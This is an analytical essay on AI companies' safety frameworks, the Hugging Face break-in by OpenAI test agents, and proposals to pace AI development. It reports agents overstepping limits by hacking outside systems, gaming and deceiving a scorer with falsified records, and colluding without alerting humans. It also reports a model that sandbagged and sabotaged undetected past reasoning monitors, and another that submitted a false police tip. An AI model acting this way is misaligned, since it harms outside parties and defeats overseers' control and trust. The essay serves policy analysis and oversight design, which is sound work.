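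This reading makes the halt clause very weak, since a company can quickly specify a standard on paper. The stronger protection is the separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and OpenAI judges whether they do. OpenAI had also planned to revise the framework before any model became Critical, and the six months after its first High cyber rating were an obvious time to do so. Instead, it announced the revision on August 18, eleven days after saying that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating. Outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare its measures with.

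### Release with restrictions

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. For Astra, OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else was to get a version that refuses dangerous requests. Software filters add further protection, and accounts that look risky face stricter limits.

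In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough at that rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 51%). Real attempts aren't independent, and the filters should catch many of those that get through, so the actual risk depends on how well refusals and filters work together.

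OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to its system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A more worrying result concerns the monitors, which rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found this mostly when testers instructed the model to hide,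 and in other tests Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even so, the finding weakens one of the safeguards that OpenAI cited to support the release. It could also affect later ratings, because a model that can underperform undetected may appear to be below a threshold when it isn't. The framework partly addresses this by letting OpenAI use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability where it suspects underperformance.

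### The UK institute's test

On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results that support the Critical rating. It had tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. The earlier network was small and weakly defended, and no model got through it until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

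| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these figures and notes that OpenAI had already rated the model Critical when it launched in November. Henry de Zoete, the institute's head, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

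The jump from no successes to nothing but successes may exaggerate a smaller improvement in ability, because the test counts only completed attacks. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks (0.8^20), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 82%. Either way, a model can go from harmless to dangerous on such a test within one generation, so a trigger based on the final outcome gives little warning. A trigger based on the number of steps completed would give more.

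Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the test. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure capability, and OpenAI's framework calls for much the same. But the test therefore supports only the rating, since the release depended on whether the safeguards work. The head start is a more serious problem for the rating, because the definition of "Critical" covers attacks that a model carries out from beginning to end. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a success rate above 75% on this network, but repeating the test can't remove the problem because every run had the same error.

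The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, before its release, but published the results about two weeks after that release and almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The test is a valuable check on OpenAI's judgement, but its results came too late to serve as a public trigger for stopping either release.

### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI puts a capability on its main list only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must reach the scale in OpenAI's definition. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

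These criteria strongly affect which harms can trigger a halt. The last one excludes most slow damage, such as job losses that build up over ten years, unless it is irreversible. The need for a test excludes harms that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI keeps a separate list of capabilities that it studies but that don't trigger a halt. In 2025 the list included models' ability to copy themselves and survive on their own, their ability to undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved there from the main list.

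Persuasion had been on the main list since 2023, but OpenAI removed it altogether in the 2025 version. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them in other ways, including by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many problems of persuasion need a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI from responding too. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. His argument is stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI's reasoning is plausible for ordinary political advertising, which has many causes and possible remedies. But a model that met the old threshold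 could talk a bank's staff into emptying its accounts or a laboratory worker into releasing a virus, and the harm could easily be severe and immediate. If models were nowhere near the threshold, OpenAI could have left it in place with little downside.

Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws. The document includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework's halt clause applies only to the three capabilities on its main list.

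### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

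OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's rule in one important respect. Anthropic is usually free to continue when it knows too little about its competitors, but OpenAI must still meet its original requirements. A rumour that a rival has a dangerous model in its laboratory would not be enough to change them, because the clause requires a system that someone has developed or released, not a forecast of one.

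However, the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more reckless. If criminals can already use an unguarded model with the same abilities, OpenAI's model adds little to what they can do, and the company could argue for removing most of its protections. It is also easy to be more protective than the least careful developer. If several companies adopted the clause and each stayed only slightly more protective than the next, they could all end up with protections almost as weak as the least careful developer's.

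OpenAI did not cite this clause when it announced Astra's release, but rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require a special announcement when this affects the decision.

### Twelve companies' policies

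OpenAI's list is fairly typical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks if Cohere's entry for malware is counted. Six cover the automation of AI research, though METR still ranks it among the three most common concerns. Only three list misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion. None of the policies lists mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

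Nine policies have conditions for halting a release and eight have conditions for halting development.

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Release and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Release only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

METR counted an older version of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause clause, so probably fewer companies now have a firm commitment to stop development. The Astra case is another reason not to read too much into the count, because OpenAI is in the top row and still continued part of the development of a model it suspected was Critical.

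Level names are not comparable between companies either. Microsoft uses "critical" for a model that makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon. In OpenAI's framework, roughly the same kind of help for people with basic technical training counts only as High. Two companies that each announced a High model could be describing different dangers and promising different responses.

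Google DeepMind builds its policy, which METR examined in version 3.0, around Critical Capability Levels. To set each level, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The levels cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. OpenAI, by contrast, treats misalignment mainly as something that safeguards must address once a model is dangerous for another reason. Google DeepMind also counts harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, so its list includes the risk that OpenAI removed.

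For weapons, Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI similarly compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is important for a trigger. If a model set off the trigger only by being much more dangerous than the last, a company could release ten in a row that each increased the danger by 10%. None would cross the threshold, although the danger would have grown by a factor of about 2.6.

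## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as evidence for slowing

OpenAI paused work in the summer of 2026 partly because of Astra's skill at hacking and partly because AI agents that the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Preparedness Framework's list doesn't cover an event like the break-in, because it concerns only what models can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nonetheless gives the incident as one of two reasons why the whole industry should slow down.

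### What the agents did

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One was OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety research group. They reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices.

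The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task was to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

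OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a software store that all the agents used, and asked the others for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and passed on their findings when their time ran out. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest.

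The agents were trying to cheat. They soon worked out how to get the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed a scoring program would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a system the group had broken into. No agent tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small trials of a method for deceiving the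 scorer.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the software store, and OpenAI erased the messages incidentally when it rebuilt the store. The leaders handling the outage did not realise what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, when agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face break-in a day later.

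The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken some private data and login credentials. They had also used four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Hugging Face replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

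### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies three times without Anthropic or the companies noticing. A fourth case came to light in August. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

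Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes milder behaviour, some of it on US government websites. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on paid data, and used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The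 police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had earlier paused some training because of the hacking cases, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. So companies slow down in response to incidents, sometimes with conditions for resuming normal work, but they choose the threshold and the response after the incident.

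| Whose tests | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited previously unknown flaws | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together |
| Anthropic, four hacking cases | A testing partner connected them by mistake | Single agents broke into real systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed it | 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Anthropic, October report | Anthropic allowed it | Minor intrusions and a false police tip |

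### From a small incident to a large one

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the Hugging Face incident points to a much greater danger. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The incident did little harm because the agents' capabilities were limited.
2. Capabilities are rising faster and faster, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.
3. In 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as this one might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
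4. Similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, so every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

Limited capability is only part of the reason the harm was small. At least one agent had a key that could delete or reboot Hugging Face's servers, but it refrained on ethical grounds. The agents lost interest in the attack when it revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Many then stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and a more capable group with the same aim might do no more damage. It might even have realised that the scorer did not check methods, and stopped on the first day.

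That is limited comfort, because the agents gathered access well beyond what their tasks required. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The agents also accidentally crashed OpenAI's software store. Both problems would probably get worse with more capable agents. Amodei's argument would be stronger if he began by noting that these agents happened to pursue something fairly harmless and that the next group might not.

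The evidence that capabilities are rising fast is much better. For example, GPT-6 Astra, released two months after the attack, far surpassed GPT-5.6 Sol on the UK institute's hardest test network. But the internet, unlike that network, has many defenders, and they will have better AI too. Amodei presents the figure of 6 to 12 months as a worry and doesn't show how it was calculated. It is best read as an early date that is hard to rule out.

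Misalignment could also fall while capability rises. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI left security systems as bait. But more training can evidently increase misalignment too. OpenAI found that serious cheating and unauthorised messages had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

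Wijk and colleagues could not settle this. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. Amodei's third step depends largely on the second question. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attackers, to analyse most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

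### Test conditions, fixable faults and one company's failure

Sceptics point to the incident's artificial conditions. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that both companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and that the models were trying to complete security tests rather than going completely rogue. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in the same kind of test.

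This is good news about ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence about unreleased models. A company's newest models run first in its own tests, often with safeguards off, and the servers at Hugging Face were real. Even for released models, a hundredfold increase in use would cancel out a hundredfold fall in the rate. It is also unclear whether the models misbehave only because they think nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked.

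The experts Axios consulted also blamed preventable weaknesses in how people had built the test environments. That is largely right for Anthropic's four hacking cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the models did not decide to break out. The testing partner had connected them to the internet by mistake, and they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

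It is also partly right for OpenAI, which had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. The monitors in use by late August would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had already repaired the software store once that month, and the agents got out again within days. More capable models will find flaws that people haven't fixed because they don't yet know about them.

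The incident strongly supports a narrow rule against running powerful agents at scale without monitoring. The case for slowing capabilities in general is weaker, because it also depends on monitoring and repairs falling behind. Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning is some evidence that they will.

Anthropic's incidents and the UK institute's tests show that the failure isn't unique to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. So far, though, OpenAI is the only company where a large group of agents is known to have organised itself. Anthropic's cases each involved a single agent, which never tried to conceal evidence. So Amodei is right that the underlying tendency is common, but there is only one known example of the frightening version.

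### What kind of evidence should count

A trigger based on one severe event needs a definition of severe. If severity is measured by damage, the Hugging Face incident falls far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework, and a trigger set at that level would respond only after a catastrophe. It would be better to define severity by what the agents did, so that escaping a sealed test and breaking into another company would qualify even if the damage was slight. In practice, OpenAI has reacted to this kind of behaviour, and by late September it had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July (Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*).

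An incident rate depends less on luck, but it depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic found four break-ins in about 481 million transcripts, or fewer than one in 100 million. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The second rate is about 25 million times the first. The institute counted a wider range of actions, but the main reason for the gap is presumably that few of Anthropic's transcripts combined a hacking task with internet access.

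An incident rate also needs a severity scale. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. A total that counts both the use of a link shortener and a break-in at another company can double without the danger changing much.

Deliberate tests have a known number of runs and can reveal a problem before anyone is harmed, but they need enough runs. Nine out of 43 is consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 35%, so it can't establish whether the rate is above or below a threshold of 20%. Testers must also think of the right situation. Anthropic has staged cases in which an agent might alter records, hide a code change or coach a human colleague, but OpenAI built its test for attacks on infrastructure only after the July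 attack. Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested.

People inside AI companies see evidence that nobody else does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. According to these sources, the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

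Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report is a good reason for outsiders to inspect the models, but not strong enough evidence to justify stopping work on them. Companies could make such evidence much more useful by letting an outside body poll their safety staff anonymously every few months, with the same questions each time.

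One remedy the insiders are debating is to keep the strongest models for internal use. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against relying on this remedy, because the model that drove it was already internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Deliberate tests are the best of these four kinds of evidence for stopping work, because an outsider can repeat them and a company can't avoid a bad result just by failing to notice it. After a severe event, a company should still suspend the activity that produced it, as Anthropic did with internet access.

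### The reward for not looking

A trigger based on incidents can count only the incidents that someone detects. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year, and a rule requires a company to halt after five known incidents. A company that detects half of its incidents finds ten and has to stop, while one that detects a fifth finds four and can continue, even though its models are just as dangerous and its monitoring is worse. New laws require developers to report some serious incidents, but those reports will also omit any incidents that the developers fail to detect.

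How many break-ins Anthropic found depended on how hard it looked. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found that set while assembling files for METR, and it contained the fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. If a fifth break-in would have halted its training, the wider search would have been much harder to justify to investors.

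A better rule would also estimate the incidents a company misses, so that the company couldn't lower its count by monitoring less. An auditor could plant 50 staged incidents in the company's logs and see how many its monitors catch. If they catch 25, the company detects about half of its incidents, so ten real discoveries suggest about 20 incidents. If weaker monitors caught only ten of the staged incidents and the company found only four real ones, the estimate would still be about 20.

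Weaker monitoring would even count against a company if the rule used a cautious upper estimate of its incidents. With 50 planted incidents, the true detection rate could be as low as about 37% for the first company and 11% for the second. Their upper estimates would then be about 27 and 36 incidents, so the second company, whose monitoring is worse, would reach the threshold sooner.

The method works only if planted incidents are as hard to spot as real ones, which is doubtful when models are learning to falsify their records. Whoever plants them would also need nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee, which Amodei proposes for embedded evaluators.

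## The Pacing the Frontier letter and Anthropic's waiting period

Besides the Hugging Face incident, Amodei gives one other reason for slowing down. He argues that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models now help build their successors. METR later found evidence of this at Anthropic. After studying internal data and interviewing staff, its researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought AI's help explained much of the speedup, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

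Recursive self-improvement became the industry's main stated reason to slow because it makes the other dangers harder to manage. In the earlier example, cutting a capability's doubling time from four months to two lowered the threshold from about 35% of the dangerous level to 12.5%. If AI keeps shortening the doubling time, a margin that was wide enough may become too narrow within months. People may also understand less about each new model once AI designs the experiments, runs them and judges the results.

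In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American found that the proposal gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he doubted the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

### The July letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

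The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

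The letter asks for the means to slow down but doesn't ask anyone to use them. It names no threshold and has none of the other four parts of a trigger. One signatory could think the slowdown should start at once and another that it will never be necessary, which probably helps explain why so many senior people signed. The 2026 letter asks nothing of the companies, whereas the 2023 letter asked them for a six-month halt, which they didn't carry out.

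The request is still useful because companies that agreed to slow down today would struggle to check on each other. In comments published with the letter, Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

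### Whether self-improvement justifies slowing

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, find three implicit claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response.

On the first claim, they find fast progress but no clear date. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling about every seven months. Models also seem to be getting better at choosing which experiments to run, though the evidence is weaker. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

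Automating tasks may not speed up progress by as much, because research might run short of computing power or good data. Skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might also not carry over to messier work. When Fist and Khan wrote, the evidence of a speed-up was mixed. Anthropic's measurements suggested a steeper trend, but an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no such trend as of August. METR's November estimate has since strengthened the case for a speed-up, at least for one company.

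On the second claim, Fist and Khan point out that Claude Mythos's jump in hacking skill alarmed governments and businesses. Jumps of that size, they say, might come every week or even every day. Defenders who get a new model before attackers do can use it to repair software, but they can't protect people from a new virus in the same way. Faster progress would also widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, which could give one company a great deal of power. Fist and Khan consider these risks plausible but hard to assess from existing evidence.

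They therefore don't call for a slowdown now. They want the government to prepare for one by monitoring automated research and developing ways to verify what companies do. If pacing became necessary, it should apply only to research activities likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. This could free people and computing power for defences, safety research and practical uses of AI.

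Fist and Khan's best argument is that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future compromise. Somebody who doubts that AI research will ever speed up dramatically gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. But Fist and Khan propose no thresholds in the assessment, and agreeing on them would be harder after a speed-up had begun, because there would be less time and more money would be at stake. Their goal of extending the US lead in AI also partly conflicts with their other goals. Restricting rivals' access to chips would provide more time, but extending the lead through faster research would use that time up.

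### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak then to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot about what goes wrong from current models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

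In September he proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors, lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
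3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a US law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
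2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal work.
3. Companies must accept embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period limits how soon a company can use a new model to improve later ones.
5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

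Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of trigger, but it depends on the company's own belief, and outsiders can't tell how close it is to changing its mind.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the first three principles but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's example leads rivals to adopt better safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and thinks even Anthropic's practices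 are far from adequate.

### How a waiting period would work

Companies have long used AI for routine parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A law against the extreme case would have to define where it begins, and Anthropic has already rewritten its own threshold for automated research more than once.

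A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

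A simple calculation shows why the comparison fits. Suppose AI does all the research and progress is proportional to the ability of the model doing it. Without a wait, ability doubles every d days. With a wait of w days, the model doing the research is at least w days old and therefore weaker than the newest one, so the doubling time rises to D, where D = d × 2^(w/D).

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
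|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 129 days | 157 days | 172 days |
| 12 days | 20 days | 37 days | 46 days |

A 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time by about 30% if AI is improving at the slower rate, but roughly triples it at the faster rate. So the rule slows a runaway loop much more than ordinary progress. These figures are only illustrative, because real research also depends on people and computing power.

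Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. It promises that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

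The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to competition and investor pressure. The competition is real. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that, a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do.

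The exemption for safety work is sensible, but some work improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a new model might repair a flawed training exercise so that later models can't cheat on it, which would make them more honest and probably more capable. It is also unclear when training ends. Companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an early checkpoint could already be very useful for research.

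annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a stricter rule:

- The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact numbers in the model, so a different model would not match it.
- For a fixed number of days after that, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing.
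- The rule applies once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't escape it through a series of small improvements.
- The auditor can allow early use in an emergency, for instance if the new model is needed to counter a harmful one.

This would make the start of the wait much easier to check. But the wait would still end on a fixed date, even if the tests had gone badly. A better rule would end the wait only once the time had passed and testers had found no serious problem. Under Amodei's second principle, the law could require this, since the government could block further use of a model that failed its tests.

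### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has modelled both the proposed wait and Anthropic's trial. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence (ASI) arrives.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90-day wait) |
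| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90-day wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures, in the first two rows, are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and calls this generous. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would probably achieve less. The superintelligence estimates come from the same underlying model, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

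The delays grow from one milestone to the next because each wait also slows the research that leads to later models. They are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström used a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait and got a longer delay of 84 days, or 14 days for each of six generations of models. That calculation assumes no progress during each wait, and Häggström still found the result hopelessly inadequate.

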